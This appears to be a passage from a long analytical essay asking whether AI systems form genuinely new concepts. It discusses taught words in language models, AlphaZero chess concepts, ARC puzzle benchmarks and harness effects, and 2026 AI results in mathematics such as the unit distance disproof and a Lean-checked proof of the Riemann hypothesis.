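Plug-in evaluation checks a description's effect, so a description can do well without capturing the concept's meaning. For example, the description for wrong answers told the model to reply with random words or characters, cut its answers short and make spelling mistakes. This produced even more wrong answers than the training examples contained, but gibberish is a different concept from a wrong answer, so someone who relied on the description would misunderstand what the researchers had taught the model.

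The longer descriptions were also not entirely Gemma's own, because Gemini 2.5 Flash produced them by summarising Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each new word. The summaries may reflect how Gemma wrote as well as what it wrote. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", which Gemma may have used more often in its answers.

Machine-only synonyms show that a word can affect a model in a way people would not expect. But brevity is a human concept, so "lack" is better evidence that a model uses words differently from people than that it has concepts they don't. The word may also have worked on Gemini because two models from the same company have things in common. The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that "lack" produced a terser tone than explicitly asking for a single sentence did. The new word may therefore mean something narrower than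 its English label, but people have words for that too, such as "curt".

Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a non-human concept when they used a new word for answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer is. People can't easily judge whether an answer has this property. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. This was partly because its answers were shorter, but using the word to ask for an answer that was also full of numbers still raised the success rate from 11% to 24%, and hardly any of those answers were short. This shows that a word can direct a model to a property that people find hard to see. It does not show that people learned the property, and the researchers had defined it themselves.

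The blog post argues that existing human languages are not rich enough to describe what models learn, and that people will need new words. But so far, researchers have mostly used the method to give new words to concepts that people chose. To name one of a model's own concepts, they would first have to find examples of it, as Schut and colleagues did in chess. No one knows under what conditions a model can describe what a new word means to it.

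### Teachable concepts, or only the teachable ones

The chess study can be read as showing that people can learn non-human concepts with enough effort. Wentworth would expect this, since he thinks people could learn most of an AI system's concepts the way islanders learn "snow". In the study, some of the best players in the world had to work through very difficult puzzles with worked solutions to go from getting a quarter of the answers right to just under half.

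The other reading is that the concepts looked teachable because the researchers had excluded the rest. They searched only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in activation space with few non-zero entries, which left out any concept that needs a curved region or several directions at once. They then discarded nearly all the concepts they found because a weaker network could not be taught them.

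The 97.6% is not an estimate of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people cannot learn. Many of the discarded vectors were probably not concepts at all, because they fitted only the position they came from. The filter also used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, with the same design as its teacher and part of the same training, so it could probably learn some things that a person could not. Consistent with this, the grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts that had passed, although four puzzles are too few to show that any one of those five was unlearnable.

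The two readings are compatible. If the gains are real, people can learn something from AlphaZero's representations that they did not get from human chess. But the study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because it included only concepts that had passed the filters.

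## Whether solving unfamiliar puzzles shows abstraction

AlphaZero formed its chess concepts during a million training steps, but people can often pick up a rule from two or three examples. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, tests whether AI systems can also learn a rule from so few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and an answer counts only if every square is right.

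A very small puzzle might use grids with a single row:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, green, yellow | green |
| Example 2 | blue, blue, grey, blue, blue | grey |
| New grid | green, blue, yellow | ? |

"Always answer green" fits the first example but not the second. "Choose the rarest colour" fits the second but gives no answer for the first, where each colour appears once. "Choose the middle square" fits both, so the answer for the new grid is blue.

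### Why Chollet chose new rules

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. A high score on a familiar task may show only how much the system was trained on that task, because a developer with enough examples can train a system to do almost any task well. A puzzle with a new rule and three examples gives a system very little to train on. Chollet also wanted people and machines to start with the same knowledge, so he limited what the puzzles require to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas of an object, a number and a simple shape.

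A later experiment shows how much a network's score can depend on the number of examples it is trained on. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ARC. A small network trained from scratch on three examples of each puzzle completed 17.6% of the test grids correctly. With 24 examples of each, it completed 77.4%. The best of the eight language models they tested scored 63.5%, but the language models had seen only three examples.

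Developers can also train a model on the general type of puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on some of the public ARC puzzles. This can teach a model which sorts of rule to try, though it doesn't reveal the rules of the hidden test puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

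### The record

Soon after the 2024 ARC competition, a pre-release version of o3 scored 88% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. On a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, the best score was 3.0% in May 2025. By December the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. In July 2026 the record was 92.5%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, which replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played these games in September 2026 and got two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

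The scores differ because ARC Prize used two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a game). As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, so Astra has to work out again anything it didn't write down. The other harness uses OpenAI's tools for managing context, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

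The choice of harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness, well above its best score on the standard one. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

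The standard score is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the higher score is probably a better guide to whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar rule, since a player who discovers a rule and then loses her notes has still discovered it. Astra also learned quickly. On the second harness at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels.

### Right answers and the rules behind them

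A correct grid does not show which rule produced it, so Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute asked models to state the rule as well as complete the grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), the group tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The group also had rules that people had written for the same puzzles in an earlier study.

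The researchers sorted the rules into three groups: rules that captured the idea the puzzle's designer intended, shortcuts that fitted the examples but missed that idea, and rules that did not fit the examples.

The one-row puzzle above is modelled on one from this study, in which models received the grids as digits that stood for colours. For the original puzzle, Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, put them in order and choose the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. In the one-row puzzle, with blue as 1, red as 2, green as 3, yellow as 4 and grey as 5, this rule gives the right output for both examples. It would also give the right answer, green, if the new grid were yellow, green, blue (4, 3, 1), but for green, blue, yellow (3, 1, 4) it gives green instead of blue. A single test grid might therefore fail to reveal the shortcut, and Claude did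 answer the original puzzle correctly.

The table shows how often each model was right when it could use programming tools, and which kind of rule it gave for its right answers.

| Solver and format | Right answers | Intended rule | Shortcut | Rule that did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
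| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 was right slightly more often than people, but more than a quarter of its right answers came with a shortcut or a rule that did not fit. The same was true of about 9% of people's right answers, leaving out rules the researchers could not classify. The models also tended to write about cells, rows and values, while people wrote about objects and shapes.

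With images, the models often understood more than their answers suggested. Many of their mistakes came from misreading the picture, such as getting the grid size wrong. Counting the puzzles it answered incorrectly, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the image puzzles but completed only 29% of the grids correctly. In text, it stated the intended rule for about 57% of puzzles and got 76% right. The gap between text and images was therefore much larger for o3's accuracy than for how often it found the intended rule. The image percentages for Claude and Gemini in the table are less reliable, because each model got only about 30 image puzzles right.

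A model's stated rule may not be the one it used to reach its answer, although the two matched more than 90% of the time. The comparison with people isn't quite fair either, since people saw coloured squares and had no digits to put in order. The models were also inconsistent when the researchers ran 48 of the text puzzles three times. A model's rule fell into the same group every time in only about 55% of cases.

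### Later models

Mitchell's group did not repeat the rule analysis with newer models, but they ran a small test on GPT-5.2 in which they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". This doesn't alter the underlying puzzles, yet accuracy fell from an average of 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The model's accuracy apparently depended partly on the digits, though it still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without them.

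In September 2026, Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, in *PotARCin*. They reasoned that someone who has really learned a rule can do more with it than complete one grid. For each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

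On 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the models completed 63% to 89% of the ordinary test grids, but passed all five further tests on 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles the researchers wrote, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

These figures look worse than they are, because a system that passed each test 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 33% of the time. The researchers also did not report how people would do on the same five tests. To check whether the variety of tests mattered, they retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed every test. Giving it each test once exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, and repeating a single kind of test five times exposed one 20.2% of the time. Much of the shortfall on these puzzles therefore seems to come from general unreliability, and a smaller part from an inability to use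 a known rule in a new way.

Mondorf and colleagues found that models with public weights were similarly unreliable. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of ten test grids for 93% of the new puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

They also measured how often this model's internal representation of a puzzle was closer to that of another puzzle with the same label than to that of one with a different label. Chance would give 50%. In one of the later layers, the figure was 73% when the labels were operations, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64.5% when they were ConceptARC's concepts. The model thus grouped the puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the concepts the designers intended. But "move" and "recolour" are human concepts too, and the researchers did not change the representations to see whether the model used them.

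None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so it is not known how often the model succeeds by using shortcuts. A shortcut based on a coincidence in a few examples would probably fail over a long game, where the player has to apply a rule repeatedly.

### Human ideas in new combinations

Even if Astra did find the intended rules, this would show that a system can use human abstractions flexibly, but not that it can form a basic concept of its own. The rules are made from ideas that people find basic, such as objects, symmetry and counting, and ARC Prize says the ARC-AGI-3 games also rely only on core knowledge.

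This limit is hard to avoid because the puzzles are chosen to be easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisers, describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". People can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, so none of them can require a concept beyond human players.

The scoring can even count against a non-human concept. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example, just as "grue" fits every emerald examined so far, but its answer on the test grid was wrong because it didn't match the result of the intended human rule. This is reasonable in a test of human-like abstraction, but a system with unusual concepts would get a low score even if those concepts fitted the examples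 perfectly.

### Whether composing a rule forms a concept

One reply is that working out a rule on the spot is a way of forming a concept, even if the rule's parts are familiar. Most human concepts, such as the fork in chess, also have familiar parts. A solver that works out "the objects at the top and bottom" from three examples has a grouping it did not have before, and can apply it to objects of any shape or colour.

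Astra's games support this reply better than the grid puzzles do. While playing, Astra invented a shorthand for the objects and their mechanisms. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to plan how to change the lengths of two coloured parts. In a separate test that let it write programs, it began a maze game with a tool for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for predicting how guards would move on patrol. It also compared its predictions with what happened. Astra therefore reused and extended its ideas within a game and drew inferences from them. If it had not met those mechanics before, it plausibly originated at least a thin concept of each.

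These concepts may not last beyond the game. DreamCoder kept its library for later problems, but the standard harness keeps Astra's notes only until the end of a game. Researchers could test for lasting concepts by letting a model play several games that share an unfamiliar mechanic, then checking whether it learned a new game with that mechanic faster than a model that had practised on unrelated games. They could also ask it to recognise cases where the mechanic was absent, as in the tests by Mitchell's group.

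Even a clear success would show only that the concept was new to the system, because the game's designer would already have had it. An unsolved problem in mathematics gives a system more opportunity to form a concept that is new to people too, since nobody knows in advance which concepts the solution will need.

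## Whether AI has added new concepts to mathematics

Mathematics provides better evidence of new concepts than chess does, because mathematicians write down their definitions. Anyone can read a definition, search earlier papers for it and see who uses it later. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems, and mathematicians began to argue about whether the solutions contained new concepts or only new answers.

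### Four marks of a new concept

Mathematicians have no agreed test for what counts as a new concept, but four criteria seem reasonable. No earlier work should contain the concept, more than one result should use it, it should make proofs shorter or easier to understand, and other mathematicians should adopt it.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes how he replaced the axioms (starting assumptions) of Garside theory, a specialised area of algebra, with slightly more general ones. This let him prove one of his best theorems in only a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra. The hard part, he writes, was sensing that something like the theorem should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and a 700-page book on Garside theory uses his language. By his account, the definitions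 therefore have all four marks. He thinks they were better mathematics than the solution to the conjecture, though the solution made his reputation.

Weaker candidates meet only some of the criteria. The definition-printing program that Benson-Tilsen imagined would often print new definitions, but hardly anyone would use them. Lenat's AM reused its concept of a prime number, but people had known about primes for more than two thousand years. A new connection between familiar concepts can be a great discovery without being a new concept, as with the AlphaZero plans that surprised the grandmasters. Mathematicians take years to adopt a concept, so any judgment about the results of 2026 is provisional.

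### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with one-unit spacing gives almost 2n pairs, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance and every pair involves two points. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance in the grid, then shrinking the grid until that distance was one unit. For example, a grid point has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 4² + 3². Shrinking the grid fivefold therefore gives nearly 6n pairs.

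| Squared distance | Ways to write it as a sum of two squares | Neighbours of each point away from the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1² + 0² | 4 |
| 25 | 5² + 0², 4² + 3² | 12 |
| 325 | 18² + 1², 17² + 6², 15² + 10² | 24 |
| 1,105 | 33² + 4², 32² + 9², 31² + 12², 24² + 23² | 32 |

In a larger grid, a point can have more neighbours at the same distance, but the number of neighbours grows very slowly. Erdős's method gives at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for n points, where c is a constant. The part of the exponent above 1 shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of any arrangement.

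In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a simpler version of the proof and individual reflections from the nine mathematicians who wrote it. The proof shows that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances.

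The proof generalises Erdős's grid. Mathematicians can treat the point (a, b) as the single number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. If a and b are whole numbers, a + bi is a Gaussian integer. Gaussian integers belong to one of the simplest number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. Each field has a degree, which is its number of dimensions as a space. The Gaussian integers form a grid in two dimensions, and the corresponding numbers in a field of degree 2f form a grid in 2f dimensions. The proof takes the part of such a grid inside a bounded region and projects it onto the plane, where many pairs of points end up exactly one unit apart.

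To find distances at which points have many neighbours, Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed number field, whereas the model used a fixed set of primes in fields of higher and higher degree. In 2f dimensions, the model's method gives at most A^f points and at least about B^f pairs at the chosen distance, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f. The number of pairs is therefore at least roughly the number of points raised to the power log B / log A. If A were 100 and B were 110, this exponent would be about 1.02. In the nine mathematicians' version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture.

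### A new use of known concepts

The model supplied the key idea. According to Alon and colleagues, it generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then used another OpenAI system to improve the presentation. The original paper has no human co-authors, as noted in Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science. The model's written reasoning includes the possibility that the best arrangements might involve numbers of enormous degree, and that this might be "a source of possible counterexamples".

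Nearly all the parts of the proof were already in the literature. Mathematicians had used the same kind of infinite sequence of number fields to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres, and one of the counting arguments resembles a published one. The novel step was to let the degree grow in a problem about points in a plane. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had thought of this step when he looked for a counterexample himself, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails, and he made no progress. Will Sawin, another of the nine, explained that the step looked unpromising because the natural generalisation of the grid gives the same bound that Erdős had found, whichever fixed field is used, so there was no sign that changing the field would help.

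The construction has had little use outside the original problem so far. Sawin tried to extend it to two related questions, about the number of different distances among n points and about unit distances in three dimensions, but found serious obstacles to both. Mathematicians did quickly begin working with the construction. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a paper by Sawin with an explicit bound, a public discussion that began the day after the announcement, and two data sets for checking or improving the result, all of which concern the original problem.

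Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, gave a "moderated yes" when he asked himself whether the proof had improved mathematicians' understanding of geometry. The proof showed that number theory has more to contribute to geometry than mathematicians had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

Another of the nine, W. T. Gowers, proposed measuring how much a proof adds to what experts know. He imagines giving an expert the shortest list of hints from which they could reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits and the expert needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possible lists. For a 40-bit list, that is about a trillion possibilities. For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample, and another, which Sawin suggested, would be to try fields of increasing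 degree. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short. He thought the list for a famous 2010s proof about the number of different distances would be much longer, because that proof introduced several surprising ideas to the subject.

Melanie Matchett Wood made a similar judgement without the formula. She believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent as much time as the nine spent on the model's proof. But without the model's claim, nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a group. Arul Shankar was more impressed. He called the proof very "human" and concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". These judgements are compatible, because an argument can be ingenious even if all its concepts are familiar.

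A later experiment supports the view that the idea was within reach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many cooperating agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Working on the same problem without internet access, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. The people who ran the experiment already knew the conjecture was false, so they may have chosen or framed the task in a way that helped. If the account is accurate, though, at least two AI systems reached the idea from existing mathematics.

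On present evidence, the counterexample uses known concepts in a new and productive way. It would come closer to containing a new concept if mathematicians treated "fix the primes and let the degree grow" as a general method in geometry, named it and used it to solve other problems.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. The Indian Express reported that they fell into 372 families of results. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error in one of them. It had formalised 300 of the remaining 719 main results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

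No expert seems to have published a survey of whether these manuscripts contain new concepts, or of which ideas came from the model and which from earlier papers. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, told the newspaper that the model had "solved entire research programmes". That describes the scale of the results, but a research programme can be completed by using existing concepts cleverly. A mathematician writing in Nautilus says that people cannot understand most of the manuscripts, which would also make any new concepts in them hard to find.

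The withdrawal shows that at least some constructions appear in more than one paper, since the other two manuscripts relied on a construction in the faulty one. A reader looking for new concepts could start with definitions and constructions that recur across several families, then search older literature for them. However, reuse by the model that invented a construction is weaker evidence than adoption by people, and this construction was wrong.

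### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year concerns prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error in this formula never grows much faster than the square root of the number. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

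ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. Some of these zeros are easy to find, and the hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of one half.

Claude first produced a smaller result about these zeros. In August 2026, it raised the proven minimum share of them with a real part of one half to 67.2%, after 650 failed ideas, according to Scientific American. The paper, Claude (2026), credits the argument to the model and says that a person posed the problem and guided the investigation. Anthropic described the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. The number theorist James Maynard told the magazine that there was no pathway from these approaches to a proof of the hypothesis. Even a minimum of 100% would not prove it, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would not change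 the percentage.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page statement and a proof in Lean. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the proof's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

### What the checks established

A Lean proof can pass its checks without proving what its author claims, because the author may have stated the wrong theorem or assumed something unproved, or the checking program may have a bug. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certification. Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis,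 and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

To guard against bugs, the reviewers ran several independently written checkers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Head Topics reports that one of the two accepted the whole argument in about three minutes. The theorem also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as those ending in 7. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still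 listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

These checks are strong evidence that the hypothesis is true. They provide no evidence about new concepts, because Lean accepts clumsy definitions as well as brilliant ones. A formal proof may not reflect the ideas its authors describe. The Indian Express mentions a preprint arguing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not match the argument in OpenAI's paper.

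### Who supplied the ideas

Alpöge's statement gives the only detailed account of how the proof was found. He began serious work on 6 October, tried several approaches, and reached a breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods. He says he steered the research towards a promising approach, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Head Topics, Claude proposed important ideas for combining existing methods into a new proof.

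IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies one of these ideas. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested making the chain's length equal to the square root of a quantity X. If X grows during the argument, this resembles the unit distance proof, in which the model also let something grow that people usually keep fixed. IBTimes UK cautions that nobody can judge the method from this detail alone.

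Alpöge also admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof, particularly the theory of higher-rank automorphic forms. Claude therefore seems to have supplied much of the mathematics near the end, including some that Alpöge cannot yet fully explain. The account still needs independent confirmation because Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude.

Alpöge has not yet published a readable paper, though he plans to simplify and explain the argument. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has posted a draft exposition. It is also unclear how long the argument would be if a mathematician wrote it for other mathematicians. Mint reports that Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, while Nautilus gives roughly the same figure as the length of the proof. At 70 lines a page, the Lean code alone would fill about 250,000 pages, so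 the figure may describe a printout of the code.

### Whether a hard problem guarantees a new idea

Even before anyone has read a proof of a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, some people would infer that it contains new ideas. In March 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI quoted Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, on why mathematicians prize such problems. He said they were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or that someone would have to find a new connection between two unconnected areas. If he was right, a correct proof must contain one or the other, even if it is buried in millions of lines of code.

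Gowers reasoned similarly about the unit distance problem. When he first heard of OpenAI's result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening "adjusting my world view", because he thought a proof would have required a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that the result was a counterexample, which a computer might find by trying many things and getting lucky. That reason for relief does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved.

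The inference is still not safe, because a problem may stay open for reasons other than a missing concept. Most people who worked on the unit distance problem were trying to prove something false, and few of them knew the relevant number theory. The Riemann hypothesis also received less effort than its 167-year history suggests. Many experts spent little time on it directly because they saw no clear path to a solution, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

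Tao's remark also leaves open which kind of novelty to expect. A connection between two areas would be a new use of known concepts, which fits Alpöge's account of combining existing methods better than a new type of mathematics would. It also better fits the hope of Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, who said that a correct and understood proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics. But the most important connections often lead to new concepts, because mathematicians have to define what the two areas have in common.

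The proof's size is poor evidence of whether it contains new concepts. In September, according to The Indian Express, Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. The translation followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's argument, so nearly all that code expressed ideas that people already had. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude* quotes Alpöge as finding "an astounding amount of mathematics" in his own proof, but a proof can use a great deal of old mathematics. Gowers's list of hints would be a better measure than length, though nobody knows how long that list would be for the Riemann hypothesis.

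### Looking for concepts in the code

Understanding AI concludes that the proof is too long, broad and rough to tell yet whether it contains new ideas that would be useful elsewhere. No expert analysis of the proof's definitions seems to have appeared by late November. Such an analysis should be possible, because every definition in the Lean files is explicit and a program can trace where each one appears.

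Researchers could start by listing the definitions that are not in Mathlib and counting how many later results depend on each. They could then measure how much longer the proof becomes without each one, much as DreamCoder selects which program fragments to keep. A definition that makes the proof much shorter might be a concept, or it might be bookkeeping that is useful only to a computer.

People would still have to compare the candidates with the literature. Mathlib covers only part of known mathematics, so Alpöge and Claude had to define any concepts it lacked, including ones that specialists have used for decades. Wood raised a similar problem with the unit distance proof, which did not properly cite closely related earlier work. If a human author had left out those papers, readers would assume that the author did not know them and had arrived at the ideas independently. Readers cannot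 assume this of a language model, which has in some sense been exposed to the earlier work in training. A definition might therefore look original because the model did not cite its source.

Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, they could compare it with Claude's proof to see whether a person and an AI system needed the same central concepts. A match would fit the view that some problems lead different minds to the same abstractions, although it could also arise because Claude and Masullo both learned from human mathematics. If the two proofs have little in common, Claude's would be a more promising place to look for concepts that people lack.

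### Proofs without understanding

Other critics think a proof nobody understands lacks what mathematicians want from a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. A mathematician who follows a proof can believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, while a person who trusts 17 million lines of checked code is relying on the checkers. De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs can establish certainty, but think the flood of machine-made ones may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof.

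In the introduction to their article, they go further and claim that none of the AI proofs has provided insight or understanding. This is too strong, because the nine mathematicians understood the unit distance proof well enough to shorten it to a few pages. The claim is more plausible for the Riemann proof, but a proof that nobody understands in November may be in textbooks ten years later. Any new concept in it is already there, but until people understand the concept, it cannot explain anything to them or help them solve other problems, so it would lack at least one of the four marks.

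Bessis complains that the mathematics profession gives the best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems and no credit for definitions, which are often where the new thinking happens. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026), similarly contrasts progress as a checklist of solved problems with progress as an open-ended activity shaped by human purposes. In an October lecture, Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide exploration but are not the destination. He warned that solving them too quickly could cut short the failed attempts from which other ideas emerge.

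The results of 2026 are an incomplete test of whether AI can form mathematical concepts, because people posed most of the problems and had already chosen the terms in which to state them. The mathematician writing in Nautilus contrasts these problems with compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI scanners build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to ask the right question and develop new mathematics, which he doubts an AI system could have done alone, though he offers no test of this. Gowers expects the gap to close, and guesses that AI will soon become very good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.
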